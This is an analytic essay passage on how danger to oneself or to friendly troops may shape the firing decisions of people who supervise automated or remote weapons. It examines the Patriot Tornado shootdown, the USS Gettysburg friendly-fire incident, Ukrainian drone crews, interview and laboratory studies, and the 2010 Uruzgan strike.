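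CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), from Rutchick's university, adds that students who killed more ladybugs reported fewer negative feelings about it. This might mean killing becomes easier with practice, or only that people who mind less kill more. Both accounts report which group killed more but not by how much, so it is hard to judge whether the effect would matter in a real decision.

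This experiment differs greatly from a drone strike. The students were not soldiers, an authority had told them to kill, and their targets were ladybugs. More importantly, they did not have to decide whether a target was a threat, and sparing a ladybug harmed nobody. The experiment measured how willing people were to kill a harmless creature, whereas a supervisor does not know whether the man on her screen is harmless. Greater willingness to kill might well lower her criterion, but the experiment could not test that.

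Jeangène Vilmer rejects the idea that distance makes killing easy. He points out that people committed many of the worst atrocities of recent decades at close range, as in Rwanda, where the main weapon was the machete. These cases show that closeness often fails to prevent killing, but it may still have some inhibiting effect, since the killers might have killed even more readily from afar.

His other objection is stronger. A drone crew may watch a man for weeks, see him with his family, and then have to count the bodies after the strike, whereas a jet pilot bombs a target other people chose and flies home. One former fighter pilot told Jeangène Vilmer that he felt much more responsible when flying a drone. Chappelle likewise says he has never seen or heard of a crew member becoming numb to using weapons.

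I would not lean on this testimony too heavily, because it mostly concerns how people feel after a strike.

Someone can fire too readily and still be miserable about it for years. The familiarity that Jeangène Vilmer describes also takes time to develop, so it may protect a man whom a crew has followed for a month, but not a stranger whom a supervisor sees for half a minute before the machine fires.

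Fear and reluctance to kill push the criterion in opposite directions, and distance may weaken both. Suppose fear lowers a soldier's criterion by 0.26, the largest shift that the rounded results of the cannon experiment support, and reluctance to kill at close range raises it by 0.4, a number invented for this example. His criterion would then be 0.14, and with a d′ of 2 he would fire on 13 of 100 civilians. If distance removed both influences, a remote supervisor with the same evidence would have a neutral criterion and fire on 16. If reluctance raised the criterion by only 0.1, the soldier would fire on 20, and moving him out of range would reduce that to 16.

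No measurement shows which case is closer to the truth. The police simulators probably cannot provide one, because officers shot at people on a video screen and knew nobody would die. They could fear the cannon but had little reason to feel reluctant to kill. Simulator results may therefore make distance look better than it is, because they capture the fear it removes much more fully than the reluctance it may also remove.

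Having only a veto might weaken the reluctance further. The students in Rutchick's ladybug experiment ran the conveyor belt themselves, and a drone pilot releases the missile, but a supervisor with a veto only lets an attack go ahead. She may feel less responsible for a death than someone who pulled a trigger, or more responsible, knowing that she was the only person who could have prevented it. The experiment could have tested this by having the belt run by itself unless the student stopped it.

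Arguments about drones have paid too little attention to the result about believed distance. If the video link made the students readier to kill and the number of miles did not, the screen and the supervisor's safety are separate matters. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automated systems, told Live Science that when she flew F-18s she saw everything through cameras and screens, much as drone crews do. In her view, the only differences are where the pilot sits and how much danger he is in.

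Jet pilots and drone pilots both see their targets on a screen, so comparing their errors on similar missions would show the effect of danger more clearly than the usual comparison between drone crews and infantry. Researchers would need to allow for the longer time that drone crews spend watching. A screen can, however, weaken a crew's reluctance to kill without making the crew safe. The French crews in Niger watched the same kind of video as crews in Nevada, but from an air base that an enemy could hit with rockets.

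## Supervisors who can themselves be attacked

The argument that distance removes fear applies only to supervisors whom the enemy cannot reach, and many supervisors of automated weapons are well within reach. Automation has gone furthest in weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because a person may have too little time to handle each one. The crews of these weapons usually sit on the ship or near the radar they defend. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles from senior review, so a weapon whose supervisor can veto its shots is easiest to field where that supervisor is likely to be under attack too.

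### The Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery shot down the second, killing its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

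The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The software identified such missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began descending towards the base.

The software also checked whether an aircraft answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.

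The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Then a symbol appeared on their screen that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide, and they sent the IFF challenge, got no answer and launched.

Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar, and a Patriot crew works near the powerful radar its battery depends on. If the symbol correctly identified such a missile, the crew was about to be hit. Self-defense was also the crew's only reason to fire on such a target. According to the US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, Patriot units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's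 investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The crew believed they were under threat, but that does not show that the threat changed their decision. Self-defence is a legal ground for firing, and a crew can act on it calmly. The RAF board named eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria and the aircraft's route, but not fear. A relaxed crew that saw the same symbol, got the same silence from the aircraft and followed the same rules might well have fired too.

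The danger to the crew may have mattered less directly. The people who designed the system and wrote its rules had good reason to protect the batteries, and in effect set the crew's criterion for firing low. They defined the missile broadly and allowed crews to fire on it in self-defence. Instructors taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and spent little time on spotting false alarms. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a US Patriot platoon leader's complaint about this kind of training: "all it trains you to do is just react".

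Moving the crew out of range might not change any of that. The army would still need to protect an expensive radar and the soldiers who depend on it, so it might keep the same rules even if the crew were completely safe.

The low criterion would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board found it a poor match for this one. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. As a hypothetical example, if the software had recognized all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 9 correct warnings and 41 false ones. A crew that fired on every warning would have been wrong about four times out of five.

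A symbol for an anti-radiation missile was probably even less likely to mark a real one. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, writes that nobody saw these missiles as a threat in the area. If the Iraqis had none to fire, every such symbol was a false alarm, and the crew would have done best to ignore them all.

Any fear the crew felt therefore came from the machine's mistake. A supervisor within the enemy's reach may have to check a classification that, if correct, means he is about to be killed. A remote supervisor can check it without that worry, which is a real advantage of distance. But distance would have helped in Kuwait only if a calmer crew had questioned the symbol, and their training gave them little reason to do so.

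The Defense Science Board describes two other friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in the same war. In one, a battery fired on a coalition aircraft that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing a member of the aircraft's crew. An attacker may aim a ballistic missile at a base or at troops some way from the battery, so the battery's crew had less reason to think they were the target, but the result was much the same. In the other, a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it, which shows that Patriot crews could come under attack, even if only from their own side in this case.

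The RAF board thought that if the crew had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The delay would have saved two people because the missile launched only on the crew's command. In automatic mode, the system would have fired during the same delay and killed them. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control.

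A minute is also far longer than the half second or so in which police officers fired in the shoot-back experiment. The Patriot crew had time to see the symbol, send a challenge and wait for a reply, so it is hard to blame their mistake on haste. They had taken in the evidence before they fired, but the evidence was wrong.

### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out.

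The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the team in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew runs its weapons, "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". The crew had good reason to expect such missiles, because the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had attacked the carrier's group earlier that night. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. According to Air Force Times (2025), the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

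According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 Greenwich time, fired its first missile in self-defence a minute later, and fired the second about 40 seconds after that. Air Force Times puts the launches slightly later, but in both accounts the officers had very little time.

The effect of personal danger is harder to isolate here than in Kuwait. The Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the whole group, and a cruise missile on that path might have been heading for the carrier, so the officers could have feared for themselves, for several thousand other sailors, or for both.

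The investigators attributed the mistake mainly to other causes, many of which gave the crew worse evidence and so lowered their d′. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of the ship's IFF system and of Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Shukla adds that the IFF system had failed an average of eleven times a day during the previous week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and nobody reported those failures up the chain of command.

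The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down. An aircraft that gives no friendly reply looks much more suspicious to someone who thinks the equipment is working, so the fault misled the sailors as well as depriving them of reliable evidence.

Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. If they had been right, almost anything still flying towards the carrier would have been an enemy, and even a calm officer would have needed little more evidence before firing.

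These false beliefs arose after the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted only two. Its crew had taken no part in planning that night's strike on the Houthis and did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people who should have challenged a bad decision did not. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that crew members failed to voice concerns and relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

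The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", a much harsher verdict than the Patriot crew received. They thought the information available to him, taken as a whole, should have led him to hold fire.

Fear does not appear among the published causes, but that is weak evidence that it played no part. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, and an inquiry into procedures and equipment has no good way to measure how frightened a captain was. The findings do establish that the crew could have made this mistake without being afraid. If a supervisor on shore had received the same picture, with the two jets marked "unknown" and the same assurance that everyone had landed, being safe would not have helped her see that the picture was wrong.

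The group also had an arrangement close to a veto. Shukla explains that it used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior countermands the action. After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The second missile had left long before then. Under this arrangement, the officers' silence while they tried to work out what was happening had the same effect as permission to fire. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that commanders should have tightened control once they knew of faults in the IFF and data links. The carrier group's staff, however, did not know how bad the cruiser's IFF problems were.

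### Drone crews near the front in Ukraine

Unlike air defence crews, who are in danger because of what they protect, many drone crews in Ukraine have been in danger because they have to work close to the enemy. Pilots of small attack drones have generally worked from cellars, dugouts and tree lines, often only a few kilometres from enemy positions, because the drone's battery and control link limit how far back they can go. Crews with larger aircraft can work from much further away.

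Both armies hunt these crews. Direction-finding equipment can locate the transmitter that controls a drone. An observation drone can follow another drone back to its launch point, or spot an antenna or a vehicle bringing batteries. Artillery, guided bombs or other drones can then attack the position. Crews try to protect themselves by moving often and placing the antenna well away from the shelter. Some control their drones through a thin trailing optical fibre instead of by radio, though an enemy can still see the launch or the people carrying supplies.

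Such a pilot sees his target on a screen, like a Reaper pilot in Nevada, but he is less safe. His position shows how exposed the supervisor of a short-range automated weapon might be. Most of these pilots steer the drone themselves, however, so their experience is limited evidence of how a supervisor would use a veto.

The danger they face also differs from that in the police simulators, where the suspect on the screen was the threat. A man whom a drone pilot sees crossing a field usually cannot hurt the pilot. The pilot has more to fear from artillery or another drone elsewhere, and killing the man does not reduce either danger.

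Fear might therefore affect this pilot differently. He may hurry so that he can stop transmitting and move, and looking at the man for less time would lower the pilot's sensitivity. He has less reason to see the man as hostile, unless he suspects he is a drone pilot or an artillery observer. The simulators cannot show how large either effect is. A better test would compare the same crews' mistakes from forward and rear positions, with similar targets and equal time to look.

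### Which supervisors are exposed

The table grades five posts by whether the person making the decision can expect bodily harm. The grades do not measure how afraid a crew feels.

| Post | Source of danger | Self-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper crew in the United States | None from the people on the screen | Absent |
| Reaper crew at a base in the region, such as the French in Niger | Rockets or a raid on the base, usually unrelated to the strike in progress | Intermittent |
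| Patriot crew | Missiles aimed at the radar, and ballistic missiles that land near the battery | Intermittent |
| Warship crew in the Red Sea during Houthi attacks | Missiles and drones aimed at the ship or its group | Intermittent |
| Small-drone crew near the front in Ukraine | Artillery, bombs and drones, often with little warning | Present |

The argument from distance applies fully only to the first post. It applies fairly well to the second, because the base will seldom be under attack when the crew is deciding whether to fire. During a rocket attack, though, the crew loses the protection of distance.

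The grade of "intermittent" is less reassuring for Patriot and warship crews, because they tend to be in danger just when they have to make a decision. On a quiet night, the crew is fairly safe and has nothing to veto. When the system shows a missile heading for the battery or the ship, the supervisor has a minute or two to decide whether the warning is correct, and his own life may depend on that decision.

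## Whether danger to troops takes the place of danger to oneself

Unlike the officers on the Gettysburg, a Reaper crew in Nevada fears only for other people, often soldiers whose controller is talking to the crew by radio. Danger to those soldiers could lower a supervisor's criterion for shooting in three ways.

One way danger to troops could affect a supervisor is through shared alarm, a bodily reaction to somebody else's danger. When she hears gunfire over the radio, her heart may race, and she may rush her decision and expect the next person on her screen to be an attacker. If shared alarm works like fear for oneself, it could also lower her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell attackers from other people.

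Feeling responsible can also affect the supervisor's decision, since she may have to live with a death or answer for it. This can happen even when her heart isn't racing. It can shift her criterion for shooting in either direction, depending on whether she would find it harder to have failed the soldiers or to have killed a farmer.

The last is a reasoned estimate of the harm a missed attacker would do, which should rise with the actual danger to the troops. It should make the supervisor readier to fire when a gunman could hit ten soldiers in the open than when the same soldiers are behind a thick wall, however frightened they sound.

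### What drone crews report

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown armed drones, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons in the United States. All of them had killed someone with an MQ-9 Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator.

Campo asked 111 crew members whether they had noticed signs of nerves just before or during their first strike, such as shaking hands, sweating, a faster heartbeat or trouble speaking. Three said no. One crew member's hand shook so badly that it was hard to press the buttons, and another could hardly talk and needed a minute before the crew could shoot.

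This supports Chappelle's account of racing hearts over the French commander's, at least for first strikes. But nearly everyone was nervous, whether or not troops were in danger, so the cause may have been the prospect of killing someone. One crew member said that adrenaline flowed "every time" a strike request came in from ground forces. That is also ambiguous, because a request means that the crew may be about to kill.

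Campo then asked how people had felt afterwards, and compared first strikes with strikes in which something particular was at stake.

| Type of strike | Any emotional response | Negative emotions | Odds ratio for negative emotions, against first strikes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 71.6% | 27.9% | – | – |
| Friendly forces in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Near or actual collateral damage | 77.8% | 66.7% | 4.1 | 0.02 |
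| Near or actual unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% | 7.2 | below 0.01 |

Campo describes the odds ratio of 3.0 as three times the likelihood, but the rate of negative emotions was a little under twice as high when friendly forces were in danger. The p-value of 0.05 is right at the usual limit, so the difference could well be chance. (The percentages for collateral damage imply an odds ratio of about 5.2, not the published 4.1.)

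For operational reasons, Campo withheld the number of strikes in the last three rows. The percentages would fit groups as small as 19, 9 and 11. If 10 of 19 people reported negative emotions after helping troops in danger, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 73 percent. Groups that small can't show whether crews mind danger to troops more or less than they mind killing the wrong person.

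Remote crews seem to mind both failing the troops and harming bystanders. One crew member felt like a complete failure because some of the enemy had survived, until the ground controller phoned to say that the weapon had helped his unit get away. Another was almost in tears on realizing how close the crew had come to causing unintended casualties. A person will lean towards firing if they dread feeling like a failure, and towards holding fire if they dread having killed a bystander.

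Pride may matter as well as distress. Four pilots felt euphoric for more than a day after a strike, pleased that the mission had succeeded or that a threat to friendly forces had been removed. Wanting to feel that way again could lower a pilot's criterion for firing, even without fear.

Some crews resist the pressure to fire. In Campo's *Distance in War*, a shorter article on the same interviews, 22 crew members describe strikes they helped stop or change because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed that following directions would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or collateral damage. These accounts are encouraging, but people are less likely to talk about a real attacker they let go, and Campo does not say how many of the strikes were meant to protect troops.

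The crews' sympathies also depended on how they had classified a person. None reported a personal connection with a target, even one they had tracked for a long time. This seems to conflict with Jeangène Vilmer's suggestion that long watching makes a crew feel closer to the man it kills. Yet they cared a great deal about soldiers they had never met and about civilians they knew they had endangered. A crew that mistakes a civilian for a fighter is therefore as indifferent to him as to any other target, and its sympathy for civilians comes too late to help him.

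The interviews have other limits. Campo relied on volunteers to remember what they had felt, since the strike videos that crews could replay did not record their emotions. He also had no access to people forced out of the job by severe trauma, though a base psychologist put their number at fewer than ten in four years. Most seriously, Campo recorded emotions after strikes instead of errors before them, and a crew member may feel terrible about a strike he decided on with great care. Linking a mistaken decision to pressure from troops in danger requires the record of a particular strike, such as the one in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010.

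### Alarm at someone else's danger

Campo also describes an F-16 pilot who observed a training mission from an MQ-9 cockpit. During the mission, a small friendly force entered a hostile village and came under fire. The pilot felt his heart rate rising "when those friendlies took fire", although neither he nor they were in real danger. He can hardly have been afraid for himself, but this is a single anecdote and nobody measured his pulse.

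Laboratory experiments suggest that stress can spread from one person to another. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes an experiment in which people had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of observers. The observers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in proportion to those of the speakers they were watching. Cortisol usually takes about 20 minutes to peak, which is too slow to explain a decision made in the first minute of a firefight.

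Heartbeats change faster, and they can respond to a screen. In *Physiological dynamics of stress contagion* (2017), Dimitroff, Kardan and colleagues showed observers videos of people speaking under little stress, under high stress or while recovering, and the observers' cardiac responses varied with the video. But a drone crew sees soldiers from above as small figures, and probably learns more about their state from the radio than from the picture.

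The people in those experiments risked embarrassment, not injury. *Exploring the neural basis for paternal protection* comes closer to physical danger. It reports brain scans of expectant fathers who watched videos of infants in threatening and neutral situations. The threatening videos increased activity in areas that included the insula and the midbrain, which also respond to threats against oneself. In some areas, the increase was larger when the infant represented the man's own child than when it represented a stranger's. The men themselves were safe, so a reaction of this kind doesn't require a threat to oneself. One can only guess whether the stronger reaction to one's own child would extend to soldiers from one's own army, and the men didn't have to make a decision while watching.

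Vieira and Olsson (2022), in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, did ask people to decide. They scanned the brains of 49 volunteers who watched what looked like a live video of another participant but was a recording of someone working with the researchers. In each of 144 trials, a coloured circle showed whether no shock, one shock or two shocks were coming to the person on the screen. In trials with shocks, the volunteer had less than two seconds to choose whether to help. If the volunteer didn't help, only the other person would be shocked. If the volunteer helped, there was about a 70 percent chance that both would be.

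Areas that coordinate rapid escape from danger, including the insula, were more active before decisions to help, at least when the volunteers had to choose early in the trial. After the scan, the volunteers rated how distressed the other person had looked in each clip and how threatened they had felt by each circle. Volunteers had helped more often if activity in their left amygdala (p = 0.006) and left insula (p = 0.047) followed their ratings of threat to themselves more closely. How closely brain activity followed their ratings of the other person's distress did not predict helping.

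People may therefore use some of the same brain circuits to defend others as to defend themselves, as the idea of shared alarm would require. But anyone who helped risked a shock, so the experiment does not isolate danger to others. The threat to the volunteer predicted helping, and a remote supervisor faces no such threat. Taken strictly, the result gives no reason to expect the same response from someone who cannot be hurt.

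The volunteers' behaviour was also less striking than their brain scans, as they did not help significantly more often when the shock was imminent or when there were two shocks instead of one. An earlier experiment with 98 people had found that they helped more often under imminent threat. Vieira and Olsson had told their volunteers to balance helping and not helping, which may have hidden such an effect. Helping in their experiment never hurt a third person, whereas a drone crew helps soldiers by killing someone who may be innocent.

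### Deciding on someone else's behalf

There is more research on felt responsibility, because economists and psychologists have long compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. In a typical experiment, someone chooses between a safe option and a gamble involving money, medical treatment or a relationship. The effect sizes below are differences between two averages, in standard deviations, and are unrelated to d′.

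On average, people take nearly the same risks for others as for themselves. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people took slightly more risk for others, with an effect of 0.10. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found an effect of 0.009, which is effectively zero.

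These averages combine effects that run in opposite directions. Batteux and colleagues found that people took more risk for others in decisions about relationships (0.57), but less in medical decisions (0.30) and when the options were losses (about 0.26). People also seem to be more cautious for others when physical safety is at stake, as Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) summed up in their title, *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*.

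Responsibility seems to make people careful about losses here. One meta-analysis attributes such caution to a wish to avoid blame, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). Choosers were more cautious for people with whom they had a reciprocal relationship (0.33), and there was no clear effect for others (0.11). But the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.155), so the evidence that the relationship matters is weak.

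A direct test offers little support for the blame explanation. *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* scored choices from 0 (always take the gamble) to 1 (always take the safe option), after drawing some participants' attention to their accountability to family or the law. When the outcomes were large and nobody had mentioned accountability, people averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.67 for someone else. When their attention had been drawn to legal accountability, people averaged 0.47 and 0.62. People were more cautious for others in both cases, but thinking about the law did not make them more cautious.

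The results on losses have another possible explanation. People often gamble to avoid a sure loss, but they may be less tempted to do so when the loss is somebody else's, because they feel it less. Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Decisions for Others*, found that 34 participants were less averse to losses when choosing for a stranger than for themselves. In *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, people gambled most to avoid their own losses, less to avoid a friend's and least to avoid a stranger's. If responsibility were the main cause, they would probably have gambled less to avoid a friend's losses than a stranger's.

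Professionals may show no difference between deciding for themselves and deciding for others. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. They made hypothetical choices about pensions, layoffs or pay, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference in the risks they took or in how emotionally aroused they felt. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.66 to 0.78, the sizes reported in earlier studies with similar high-stakes scenarios.

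Even a reliable tendency towards caution would not tell us whether a supervisor is inclined to fire during a firefight, because holding fire risks the soldiers' lives and firing risks the life of the man on her screen. A supervisor who feels responsible mainly for the soldiers will regard firing as the cautious choice.

How the supervisor learns of errors may encourage that view. A crew protecting troops may hear within seconds that a missed attacker has killed someone, because the soldiers' controller is on the radio, and the supervisor may have to explain herself to him. If the crew kills a civilian, nobody on the radio reports the error, and the crew may go on believing that he was a fighter unless someone investigates.

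### The missing experiment

A shoot-or-hold-fire task could answer much of this question if it varied the threat to the participant independently of the threat to a teammate. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several come close.

In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, civilians and military cadets controlled a simulated drone. In some missions, five people suddenly appeared where a missile was about to hit, and the participant could redirect it so that it killed one person instead. As in remote supervision, the participants were safe while other people's lives were at stake. But they knew who would die whichever option they chose, so they had no uncertain evidence to judge, and researchers cannot calculate a criterion from their choices.

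*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* used a relevant task, but the threat was only to the participants themselves. Military personnel had to tell friends from foes, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but did not measurably change how well they told the two apart. Less clear images made them readier to shoot, so they hit more enemies and also more friendlies. A supervisor with a poor video feed might therefore fire too readily even if nobody is in danger.

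The gun-or-phone task that Hashemi and colleagues used would be the easiest to adapt, since participants already receive a shock for some errors. In the new version, the shock for a missed gunman could go to the participant, to a teammate on a video link, to both, or to nobody. Shooting a man with a phone should always result in a shock to a third person, who would stand in for the civilian.

The condition in which both are at risk is essential because soldiers on the ground are usually in danger alongside their comrades, and distance removes only the danger to the person who decides. The table shows two possible results for people who have a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion when nobody is at risk. In the first, the effects of the two dangers add. Danger to oneself lowers the criterion by 0.26, as the cannon may have done, and danger to a teammate lowers it by an invented 0.13. In the second,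 either danger alone lowers the criterion by 0.26, and a second danger has no further effect.

| Who may receive a shock for a missed gunman | Wrongful engagements per 100 civilians if the dangers add up | Wrongful engagements per 100 civilians if either danger is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 16 |
| The participant | 23 | 23 |
| The teammate | 19 | 23 |
| Both | 27 | 23 |

The last row applies to a soldier within range, and the row above it applies once he is moved out of range. Moving him spares eight civilians in 100 if the effects of danger to himself and danger to other troops add up, and none if either danger alone produces the full effect.

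The same experiment could separate alarm from a reasoned estimate of the harm each mistake would do. In some trials, the teammate's shock should come at random, whatever the participant does. Someone calmly weighing the harm would ignore a shock she can't prevent, so a lower criterion in those trials would be a sign of alarm. To test felt responsibility, the researchers could tell half the participants that the teammate will learn who made each decision. As in the proposed test of self-threat, some participants should have a button that stops the shot instead of one that fires it.

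This would take a fairly large study. With 48 armed and 48 unarmed figures in each condition, one person's criterion has a standard error of about 0.15 from chance alone, more than half the shift attributed to the cannon. Detecting a smaller effect of danger to a teammate would therefore take dozens of participants. Pairs of soldiers from the same unit would be better participants than strangers, and recorded radio traffic could make the danger more vivid. Even so, a mild shock to a colleague would probably provoke a weaker reaction than a crew has when a platoon is under fire.

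## What real strikes show about remote crews protecting troops

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence about remote crews protecting troops comes from real strikes, especially those that went so wrong that a general investigated. Two of these are well documented. In Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew in Nevada watched a group of vehicles for soldiers who were several miles from the vehicles. In Kabul in 2021, the troops in danger were at an airport that a bomber had attacked three days earlier.

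### The Uruzgan strike

At 02:45 on 21 February 2010, three helicopters left a US base in Uruzgan carrying 12 Special Forces soldiers, an air controller and about 50 Afghan police officers and soldiers. The force was going to search the village of Khod, ten minutes away, for a workshop that made roadside bombs. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from the Army's investigation file in *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

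The soldiers had good reason to be nervous. The team had fought the Taliban 22 times on its previous tour, and an ambush on an earlier mission had wounded five of the ground commander's men. The controller, who relayed messages between the commander and the aircraft, was on his last mission before going home and later said his "level of anxiety was high". The team could not begin its search until 06:15, so it waited in the dark for about three hours, listening to intercepted radio messages in which Taliban fighters called for reinforcements and talked about surrounding the Americans.

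Shortly before five, the crew of an AC-130 gunship circling overhead found vehicles five or six kilometres from the nearest soldiers. The ground commander asked the gunship to fire in front of the vehicles. The gunship's commander hesitated, because his infrared sensors showed people in the vehicles but not whether they included women or children. He asked a Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to take a closer look.

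The soldiers in Khod had no receiver for the drone's video, so they depended on what its pilot told them. He soon reported "definite tactical movement", and the rules on self-defence treated tactical manoeuvring as a sign of hostile intent. He later explained that he would expect "normal civilians" to move at random, and these people did not. Some seemed to be acting as lookouts. Gregory points out that civilians travelling through Taliban country might well post lookouts too.

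The crew searched hard for weapons. The pilot told investigators first of perhaps 200 sightings of long, cylindrical objects, then that the crew had seen about 30 weapons, and finally that the crew's image analysts had definitely identified only one or two. Investigators put the number of positively identified weapons at three in the whole three and a half hours. Rifles are common in rural Afghanistan, so three among more than 30 people was poor evidence of an attacking force.

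At 05:22 the controller conceded that the rules did not yet permit an attack. The ground commander thought the vehicles were too far away and the evidence of weapons too weak. The gunship was running out of fuel, which left the Predator crew to follow the vehicles.

According to *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016), the vehicles then changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the soldiers. When a third vehicle joined them, the Predator crew treated it as hostile too, calling this "guilt by association".

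The image analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida were watching the same video. They typed what they saw into a chat room that the soldiers could not read, and the Predator crew radioed its own version to the soldiers.

| What the analysts reported | What the Predator crew said |
|---|---|
| Children, also described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military-aged males" |
| The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area | The vehicles might be moving round the soldiers' flank |
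| Nothing about two weapons in one particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in it |

Lewis and Vavrichek quote some of the crew's conversation. One crew member responded to a report of children with "I really doubt that 'children' call". A crew member also said that a child helping a man of military age was therefore guilty. Another comment expressed the hope that they would "get to shoot the truck with all the dudes in it".

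The soldiers then received further intelligence about a possible ambush and called for an air strike. Kiowa helicopters hit the vehicles with Hellfire missiles and fired rockets at people nearby. The pilots stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that some of the passengers were women. The Predator never fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*.

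Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* recounts that a military lawyer had come in late to watch the video. Under another plan, helicopters would have stopped the vehicles to find out what the passengers were doing, but the attack came before anyone could carry out that plan.

### The findings and the death toll

Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. His report criticized people at every level, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010):

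- The Predator crew reported inaccurately, and ignored or downplayed information that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force.
- The command posts in Afghanistan functioned poorly. They failed to analyse the situation properly or to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.
- The ground commander was patient for several hours, but had no clear understanding of who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

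General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

Explaining the crew's error to the press, US spokesman Rear Admiral Gregory Smith said the crew could see only a handful of passengers in the back of a pickup truck, while the others were in closed cars. CTV News quoted him as saying that the crew "did not report the ambiguity of what they were seeing". Honest reporting would have meant telling the soldiers that the crew did not know who was in two of the three vehicles.

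Accounts of the death toll still differ. U.S. Forces Afghanistan reported "up to 23" dead and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, reported that the investigation had counted 23 dead men, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child. Gregory estimates 15 to 21 dead.

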